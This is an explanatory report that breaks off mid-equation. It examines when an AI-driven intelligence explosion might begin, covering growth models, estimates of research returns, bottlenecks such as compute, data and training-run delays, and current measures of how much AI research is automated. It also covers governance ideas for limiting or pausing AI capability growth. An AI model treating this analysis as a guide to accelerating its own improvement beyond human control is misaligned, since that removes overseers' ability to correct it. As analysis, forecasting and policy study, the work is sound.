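# What could bring an AI intelligence explosion forward, and what could delay it

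## What is an AI intelligence explosion, and what determines when one starts?

An AI intelligence explosion is a steep acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research themselves. Nobody has yet seen one. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century, and for decades people discussed it mostly outside universities. It is now a practical matter for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The economists Davidson, Halperin and colleagues point out in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced plans to use their models to develop the next ones.

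### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He expected people to build the first such machine and ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

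Good called this machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Later writers often drop that condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the sentence in full.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in formal steps in *The Singularity* (2010). He found that it depends mostly on one assumption, which he called the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If instead a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point and there is no explosion. Another philosopher, David Thorstad, thinks diminishing gains of this kind are likely. His *Against the singularity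 hypothesis* (2022) argues that the case for explosive self-improvement rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. Logic alone cannot settle the dispute, because the answer depends on how much further improvement each round of research produces.

Forecasts of the date have a poor record. Chalmers records that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a "singularity" (a common synonym for the explosion) would happen by 2021. Yudkowsky no longer endorsed that estimate by the time Chalmers wrote. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades.

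### How fast counts as an explosion

Good's passage contains no figure for speed. A working definition comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. It defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. At ten times today's pace of research, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. The definition excludes rapid progress at a steady rate and bursts of progress that come only from spending more on chips.

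Some economists use the term only for growth that becomes infinite in finite time. An old example of Yudkowsky's, which Chalmers quotes, shows how that could happen in theory. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work by designers who are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings fitting into four years. Chan and colleagues note that a July 2026 paper by the economists Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek gives conditions under which automated research labour and economic output both grow to infinity by a finite date.

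The philosopher Toby Ord, reviewing such models, doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally; they expect the model to stop matching reality at some earlier point. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also shows that the strict definition excludes some very fast growth. If a quantity A grows at a rate equal to A multiplied by its own logarithm, it eventually outruns every exponential curve but never reaches infinity at any finite date. Such growth could easily squeeze years of progress into months, so the looser definition is more useful for asking about dates.

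Chan and colleagues concede that they have no precise test for when an explosion has begun. They suggest watching the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of improvement in algorithms. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) points out that the standard growth equations also don't show how early an observer could tell real acceleration from steady exponential growth.

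An intelligence explosion also differs from a general economic boom. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which software copies of human brains do the world's work and the economy doubles within months. No mind in that model is smarter than a human, so none designs a smarter successor.

AI could speed up its own development through better chips, better software or both. New chip designs need factories and data centres that take years to build, whereas a developer can use an improved model for research almost immediately. Much of the recent literature therefore focuses on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and code drive progress while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. This requires self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without more outside inputs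 such as chips or human researchers.

### The inputs to AI progress

Progress in AI depends on four inputs: compute (computing power), algorithms (the methods by which a model learns and works), data (what the model learns from) and research labour (the effort that goes into finding improvements). Research labour used to be entirely human, but AI now does some of it.

Developers divide their compute among three uses, and a chip in use for one is not available for the others. Training compute goes into building a model. Experiment compute goes into testing ideas, often on small models, before a developer commits to a large training run. Inference compute goes into running a finished model, for customers or for the developer's own staff.

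Once models can do research, inference compute determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Chan and colleagues offer a rough calculation. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (short fragments of text) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction. Frontier companies today employ thousands. The calculation assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than current models. It also leaves open whether so many researchers would have enough compute for experiments, or enough useful work, to keep them all busy.

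*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways that better models add to this labour. One is greater capability, which means that AI can perform a larger share of AI research tasks, taking on some that previously needed a person. The other is greater efficiency, which means that AI produces more research per unit of compute on the tasks it already performs. This is like adding automated researchers, since the same chips can run more of them.

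Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so when it doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Using ten times as many chips therefore raises effective compute by the same amount as making the algorithms ten times as efficient.

An example with round numbers, which are not measurements, shows how the two combine. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12 times a year. If growth in compute slows to twofold, effective compute grows 2 × 3 = 6 times a year. Because growth compounds, the twelvefold gain that used to take one year now takes ln 12 / ln 6, or about 1.4 years, a delay of about five months. Even if compute stopped growing, efficiency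 alone would deliver the same gain in ln 12 / ln 3, or about 2.3 years.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for a twelvefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3x | 12x | 1 year |
| 2x | 3x | 6x | about 1.4 years |
| 1x (no growth) | 3x | 3x | about 2.3 years |
| 2x | 2x | 4x | about 1.8 years |

The first three rows assume that efficiency does not depend on compute, which is doubtful because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and some algorithms help mainly at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training compute is high and relatively small ones when it is low. The last row assumes that slower growth in compute also reduces efficiency growth from threefold to twofold, which roughly doubles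 the delay, from five months to a little over nine.

If an explosion compressed a year of growth into each month, effective compute would have to rise twelvefold every month instead of every year. In a software-driven explosion, nearly all of that growth would have to come from better algorithms.

### Date, speed and safety

The timing of an intelligence explosion's start, its speed and its safety are separate questions, although people often treat them as one. The difference is easy to see in the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Yudkowsky describes while warning that he does not mean it as an argument by analogy. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the reaction by slowly drawing a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. The reaction began to sustain itself when each neutron produced, on average, slightly more than one new neutron. The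 figure that day was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the pile had reached 1.0006 from the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The outcome was safe because Fermi understood the process well enough to increase the reaction in small steps and to shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

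When an intelligence explosion starts depends on how soon AI systems can do enough of the research, how much compute is available to run them, and whether their extra effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Chan and colleagues judge that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to trigger an explosion, but that the gains from newer systems are probably getting close to that level.

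Some factors could move that date and little else. Imagine that one essential research task, such as deciding which large experiments are worth running, resists automation for a year longer than developers expect, while their chips and algorithms stay as they are. The start slips by a year, and the explosion afterwards runs just as it would have done. (If developers spent the year piling up chips, it would run faster, so a real delay seldom leaves the speed untouched.)

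The speed of an intelligence explosion can change without changing when it starts. Ord highlights the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one model to the better model it helps to build. Training runs can currently last three months or more. Suppose two developers automate their research on the same day, but one has to train each new model from scratch while the other can improve an existing model within a week. The second can complete about a dozen rounds of improvement during a single training run by the first. Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

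A measure can also improve the outcome of an intelligence explosion without changing its date or speed. A sudden advance in AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to patients one at a time. A government that pays for better medical countermeasures in advance makes an explosion less dangerous. A fast explosion is also not necessarily bad. Yudkowsky argues that whether a very powerful AI is good or bad depends on its goals.

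### Older lists of what could speed it up or hold it back

Researchers listed such factors well before AI systems could do any research. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon named several accelerators: more hardware, better algorithms, massive datasets, progress in psychology and neuroscience, faster science in general, economic incentives and the advantage of being first. They also named several "speed bumps": Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, might end; researchers might use up the easy discoveries; society might collapse; or people might not want to go ahead. Both lists concerned progress toward human-level AI, so they were more about when an explosion would start than how fast it would go.

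Chalmers had used the word "defeaters" two years earlier, in a narrower sense than it suggests. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are bad circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are a lack of desire to continue, or active prevention by legal, financial or military means. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because they mean that the ability itself is missing. Chalmers classed them as "structural obstacles", which he thought were a less serious threat to his conclusion than defeaters.

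Many of the factors on these lists have turned out to matter. Hardware, algorithms and data are the main inputs that forecasters now try to measure. The economic incentive has grown very large. Chan and colleagues cite a figure showing that frontier AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. The first friction they discuss is that easy discoveries run out. Neuroscience looks less important than it once did, and they don't include it in their account of where software advances come from, though Good was right to bet on "vast artificial neural circuitry".

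Chalmers thought it entirely possible that people would try to prevent research that could lead to an intelligence explosion, but doubted that they could keep it up indefinitely. Chan and colleagues have since asked governments to consider limits on how much AI capabilities may rise within a given period, ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and tools for checking that companies and states keep to any agreement on pace.

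## When would AI research done by AI keep speeding itself up?

Good assumed that each generation of machines would improve the next by enough to keep the process going. Economists have turned that assumption into a condition that researchers can check, at least roughly, against data. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but each further improvement takes more research to find.

### How the loop works

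Researchers at frontier AI developers now think of software changes, test them, and build the ones that work into the next model. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what happens once AI can do all of that work. An improved model needs less computing power to run or is better at research, so the same chips support a larger or more able AI workforce. That workforce finds the next improvement sooner, which makes it larger or more able again.

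Chan and colleagues estimate that one company would start with about 20 million AI researchers. Even the low end of their range, 2 million, is hundreds of times the research staff of a frontier company. Full automation would therefore bring a one-off jump in research effort, whatever happened afterwards. It is harder to tell whether progress would keep accelerating after the jump.

Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, so this kind of feedback already exists. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research may differ because AI takes over a growing share of the work, so each improvement speeds up more of the process than the one before.

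### The condition for acceleration

Chan and colleagues start from an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1 − b) × E^l

Here A is software quality, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is effective research labour. The exponent *l* describes how much extra labour speeds up improvement. At *l* = 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed. The exponent *b* describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If *b* is above zero, a workforce of constant size makes smaller and smaller percentage gains.

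Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If developers make the software twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. (Some improvements make models more capable instead of cheaper. E is then proportional to A only if greater capability counts like extra researchers, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.) Putting A in the place of E, with a constant c for everything that stays fixed, gives:

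dA/dt = c × A^(1 + l − b)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(l − b). It rises as the software improves only if *l* is larger than *b*. The ratio *r* = *l*/*b* is the returns to research, so the condition for acceleration is *r* above 1. At exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate. Below 1, it slows down. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent 1 + *l* − *b*, which passes 1 at the same point.)

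More intuitively, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. Once AI does the research, each doubling in quality also doubles the research effort. If that extra effort produces more than one further doubling in quality, progress speeds up.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold by treating AI research like a chain reaction. Burtsev uses the ratio of how much a small gain raises later research productivity to how much harder the next gain becomes. For the equation above, this ratio is exactly *l*/*b*. In his basic model, extra money or staff speeds up progress without changing the ratio, so fast progress doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. A developer could also cross the threshold some time before anyone noticed progress accelerating.

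Several developers together may keep AI research speeding itself up even if none of them could alone. Suppose each gain at either of two companies leads to 0.8 of a further gain at the same company and, through published ideas, shared tools and staff who change jobs, 0.3 of a gain at its rival. Each gain then leads to 1.1 more across the two companies, which is enough to sustain the speed-up, whereas 0.8 at one company alone is not.

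### What past progress suggests about r

The most widely used estimates of *r* come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, and measured results using existing estimates of how fast the software had improved. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

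The uncertainty is large. The 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right, is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. For the other two fields, the intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the true value in those fields could easily be below 1.

Counting papers is also a crude way to measure effort. Ho and Whitfill note that the transformer uses "residual connections", which were inspired largely by computer vision research that a count of language papers misses. They therefore also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and spending on compute since late 2022. In continuous growth rates, where 0.69 means one doubling a year, software efficiency grew at about 1.1, compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight and staff the rest, research inputs grew at about 1.15, which puts *r* at roughly 0.96. Changing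 the measure of effort therefore moves the estimate for language models from well above the threshold to just under it.

Existing estimates of *r* could be too high because developers' compute grew rapidly over the years they cover. Some gains that researchers credit to better software may have depended on larger training runs, as the transformer's did. If so, the same research effort would achieve less on a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour and compute combine in the simplest standard way, holding compute fixed cuts every estimate of *r* by about two-thirds, to below 1. Researchers have not settled how much more compute experiments need. Chan and colleagues conclude from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a software-driven explosion is impossible if that need grows in proportion to the size of frontier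 training runs.

Estimates of *r* could also be too low. Most leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as further training on particular skills or better tools for the model to use. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often raised a model's performance in particular domains as much as five times the training compute would. Counting researchers may also understate the effect of better AI, since a great many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one. Finally, Ho and Whitfill think the number of academics and their compute probably grew more slowly than those of companies. If so, including academic work would lower the estimated growth in research effort and raise the estimate of *r*.

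These errors do not obviously cancel out. The compute problem is the most serious because it concerns the case a software-driven explosion requires, where software improves while the number of chips hardly changes.

### From r to a date

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three fields, which gives *l* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01. The ratio *r* is then about 1.39, and *l* − *b* is 0.39. Each doubling in software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

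For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency today. For progress to become ten times as fast, software quality has to double log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, times. They round this up to nine and add up the series:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The clock starts when AI takes over all the research, and most of the acceleration comes late. At today's steady rate, 8.5 doublings would take about 38 months, so progress over the whole 17 months averages little more than twice its present speed. The ninth doubling, however, takes only about two weeks. Carried further, the equation makes progress a hundred times as fast less than two months later, and infinitely fast after about 19 months. (*The Singularity Has a Distribution* also gives a version that becomes infinite after about 17 months, by treating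 4.5 months as the doubling time at the starting rate and not as the length of the first doubling.)

The table applies the same formula to other values. Only the row with *l* = 1.40 comes from Chan and colleagues.

| *r* | *l* | *b* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 1.92 | 1.01 | 53% | about 9 months |
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | about 17 months |
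| 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.01 | 87% | about 31 months |
| 1.39 | 0.70 | 0.505 | 87% | about 32 months |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 100% | never |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 115% | never |

The wait is 31 months with Ho and Whitfill's lowest central estimate and 9 months with their highest. But the wait doesn't depend on *r* alone. In the two rows of the table where *r* = 1.39, halving both *l* and *b* almost doubles the wait. This matters because *l* = 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas in the economic model behind the equation *l* is at most 1, because people duplicate one another's work.

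The length of the first doubling has a simpler effect, since every later doubling scales with it. Forethought settled on about six months, between estimates of eight months for training efficiency and four months for the efficiency of running models. Using six months instead of 4.5 lengthens a 17-month result to 23 months.

At *r* = 0.8 the loop slows down. If *b* stays at 1.01, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and nine doublings take about 76 months. By then, doublings come at 28% of their initial rate. Software still improves faster than linearly, but it eventually falls behind any steady exponential.

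That calculation leaves out the initial jump in the workforce. Suppose that full automation immediately makes progress ten times as fast and that *r* is 0.8 afterward. The first nine doublings take under eight months, compared with more than three years at today's steady pace, and progress doesn't fall back to its present rate for more than two years. Chan and colleagues would not call this a software-driven intelligence explosion, because the acceleration does not sustain itself. But progress can still surge temporarily when *r* is below 1.

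Better chips could also keep the loop going. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes an explosion in which AI has to improve both software and chip technology, and another in which it also has to speed up chip production. These would come later than a software-driven explosion, since production is likely to be the last part AI takes over and new factories take the longest to build.

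### Harder ideas, scarce data and stubborn tasks

The equation allows for diminishing returns through *b*. Chan and colleagues cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that keeping up the same rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development took substantially more research labour over time. An explosion could still happen if the workforce grew faster than research got harder. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, whereas an automated workforce that doubled every 4.5 months would take about two and a half years.

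Progress can keep accelerating, though more slowly, even if the effective research workforce grows somewhat less than software quality. At *r* = 1.39, each doubling in quality must add at least 65% to effective research labour for progress to accelerate. At *r* = 1.2, it must add at least 78%.

The value of *r* cannot stay above 1 forever, because software cannot improve without limit. Burtsev shows how a loop can sustain itself for a while, then fade as developers near the limits of one research approach, until a new one gives them more room to improve. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress becomes ten times as fast when software is about 370 times as good as at the start. It is unknown whether software can improve that much on a fixed stock of chips.

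Data may run short earlier. Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, people will probably add text to the internet too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for models that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have got round this by having models generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. AI research suits that method fairly well, since an AI system can change some code, run it and measure the result. Tests in biology are slower, noisier and more expensive.

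A shortage of data may therefore be more likely to limit an explosion to certain kinds of task than to prevent it. Ord thinks that even with unlimited compute, AI could perform poorly at tasks where the quality of an answer is hard to check. Ho and Whitfill would think a software-driven explosion less likely if better data turned out to account for most past software progress, and they suggest controlled experiments to find out.

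Some research tasks may take longer to automate than others. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones builds a model in which AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. In the extreme case, every project needs some human work that nobody can speed up. If that work takes 10% of the time today, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI finishes everything else instantly.

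The share of research work that needs humans can keep shrinking, which raises the maximum speed-up. If it halves every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the maximum rises from 10 to 20 to 40 times. The economists Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) analyse automation in both software and hardware and conclude, as Chan and colleagues report, that sufficiently fast automation can in principle trigger an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be the last to be automated, or on how much they will slow the rest. A human task that remains 10% of the work for several years would delay an explosion by about that long, unless a tenfold speed-up counts as one.

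### Training runs and the time between rounds

Each improvement also takes time to produce an AI that is better at research. Chan and colleagues consider training runs, which take three months or more, the most significant delay of this kind. In their calculation, the third doubling takes about 2.6 months, which is less time than one training run. To stay on schedule after that, developers would have to achieve more with each run, shorten the runs or avoid them.

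AI developers can keep improving a model after its main training, and they can use more efficient training methods to reach the same capability in less time. However, efficiency gains used to shorten a training run can't also be used to train a stronger model.

Ord's analysis of generation time, the length of one trip round the loop, explains why these delays matter so much. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI progress comes in steps. Progress can speed up because each step is larger or because each step takes less time. If steps can never be shorter than some minimum, only a limited number fit into a year, so the year's total progress is finite however large each step is. Even if steps keep getting shorter, progress may not become infinite in a finite time. If the second step takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long and the fourth a quarter, the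 total time still grows without limit.

Some loops are much faster than others. According to Ord, developing a successor to today's chip-printing technology takes decades, improving the methods for the main training run takes months, and improving scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps) can take seconds. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if the model inside them stays the same.

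*The Singularity Has a Distribution* proves that any fixed delay rules out infinite progress at a finite date. A delay also limits acceleration, because in Burtsev's model each trip round the loop can multiply the pace of progress by at most *r*, no matter how much research effort the developer adds. At *r* = 1.39, a tenfold increase in pace takes at least seven trips. If each trip takes three months, the first tenfold increase takes at least 21 months, close to the 17 months calculated without delays. The next takes at least another 21 months, instead of less than two. If each trip takes one week, each tenfold increase takes at least seven weeks.

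A three-month delay does little to postpone the first large acceleration, but it makes everything afterwards much slower. Ord expects growth during an explosion to speed up at first, as AI shortens the time between rounds (the generation time), then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once that time reaches its minimum, and finally level off as capability approaches a ceiling. He warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. He suggests that governments could require frontier developers to report their current generation times.

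### Many researchers at once

The 20 million AI researchers are useful only if they can work on different things. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) compares research with ordinary production. A company that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as much of the same product, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved hardly more than one team would have.

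Under the standard equation, enough researchers could make any amount of progress in ten minutes, which Trammell considers implausible. Engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive have to find a change, make it and test it, usually several times. Adding engineers cannot remove the waiting between those steps. AI experiments likewise contain computations that cannot begin until earlier ones finish, and researchers have to learn from one another's results before choosing sensible next steps.

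Trammell therefore adds a variable for the technology used to divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results, such as software that lets many AI agents work as a team. If this technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual condition on *r* still applies. If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI software itself, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without starting an endless acceleration.

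AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people. They can start from identical knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time improvement, but not to remove the limit. Copies of one model also tend to share the same blind spots. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

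Trammell's argument affects how far we can trust the historical estimates. If AI software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, there will be no explosion in his model either. If it has improved faster, the question stays open, because past research never involved millions of workers joining within months. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, to see when extra agents stop helping. Nobody has measured this limit well enough to say how much it would delay an explosion.

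### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that long-lasting, accelerating growth is an extraordinary thing to claim and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He doubts it because ideas get harder to find, one slow component can hold back a whole process, and physical limits eventually stop any growth. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance, as in computer chess.

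Ord explains that chess ratings are a logarithmic scale, so a program whose rating rises by the same amount every year multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor every year. The same progress looks linear in ratings and exponential in odds, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence about whether better AI will produce proportionately more research.

Physical limits exist, but they may be too far away to matter here. An intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues use the term, does not have to go on forever or reach the limits of intelligence. The 370-fold improvement in their calculation is about what developers would achieve in just over three years if software kept doubling every 4.5 months. Unless progress would stall before reaching that level anyway, physical limits don't prevent a large acceleration.

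Thorstad's arguments about bottlenecks and the quality of the evidence are stronger. Accelerating curves have fitted long stretches of history before and then failed. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* gives an example from 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to one to two thousand years of world population data. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, which is about a month away.

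Estimates of *r* have a similar weakness, because they come from a period in which people did most of the research and compute grew every year, and forecasters apply them to a period in which neither would be true. Ord concludes that returns above 1 over some range are evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 are evidence against it, but that neither is conclusive, because the outcome also depends on how the returns change later and how short each round can become.

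## How much AI research is automated now, and has progress sped up?

The calculations in the last section count time from when AI takes over all AI research, which has not happened yet. Chan and colleagues report that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, but people still choose the goals and judge the results.

### What the developers report

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code. The 80% figure covers lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It may be too low, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools.

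In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise means coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

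Surveys of researchers give higher estimates. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model, as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report, warns that such surveys are hard to answer accurately. In METR's own survey (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

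Anthropic has since tried to measure research as well as code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

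Anthropic compiled the index itself from Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly and, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, to have outside evaluators monitor key metrics.

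If the 26% of research work that AI leads had taken 26% of the time, and AI now finished it instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would run about 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because people have to supervise the AI.

Supervision already takes a lot of time. Anthropic ran about 30,000 research and engineering agents at once in August. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic workforce study that found agents together had worked more hours than the company's employees since March. But the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

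OpenAI has published less that outsiders can interpret. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, so the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases of this kind.

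### Tests of research ability

The best-known outside measure is METR's time horizon. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half its attempts. According to Anthropic's summary, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four.

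METR's time horizon test has almost stopped working for the best models. A model's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. METR could say only that Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, close to the most it could measure without new tasks. With its current tasks, METR could not reliably distinguish a newer model with a horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 200.

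Anthropic's own tests show uneven progress. In one, Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The goal in this test is fixed, and the computer can check every attempt.

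In another experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and they designed all the tests themselves. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's potential in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

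Judgement about what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and had models suggest an alternative. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

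Success on tests also does not guarantee useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its capability index. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

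### Does each better model help enough with the next?

Progress could start to sustain its own acceleration before AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues model the current situation, where people and AI work together. They ask whether a small improvement in one AI model helps researchers enough to produce at least as large an improvement in the next.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

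return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

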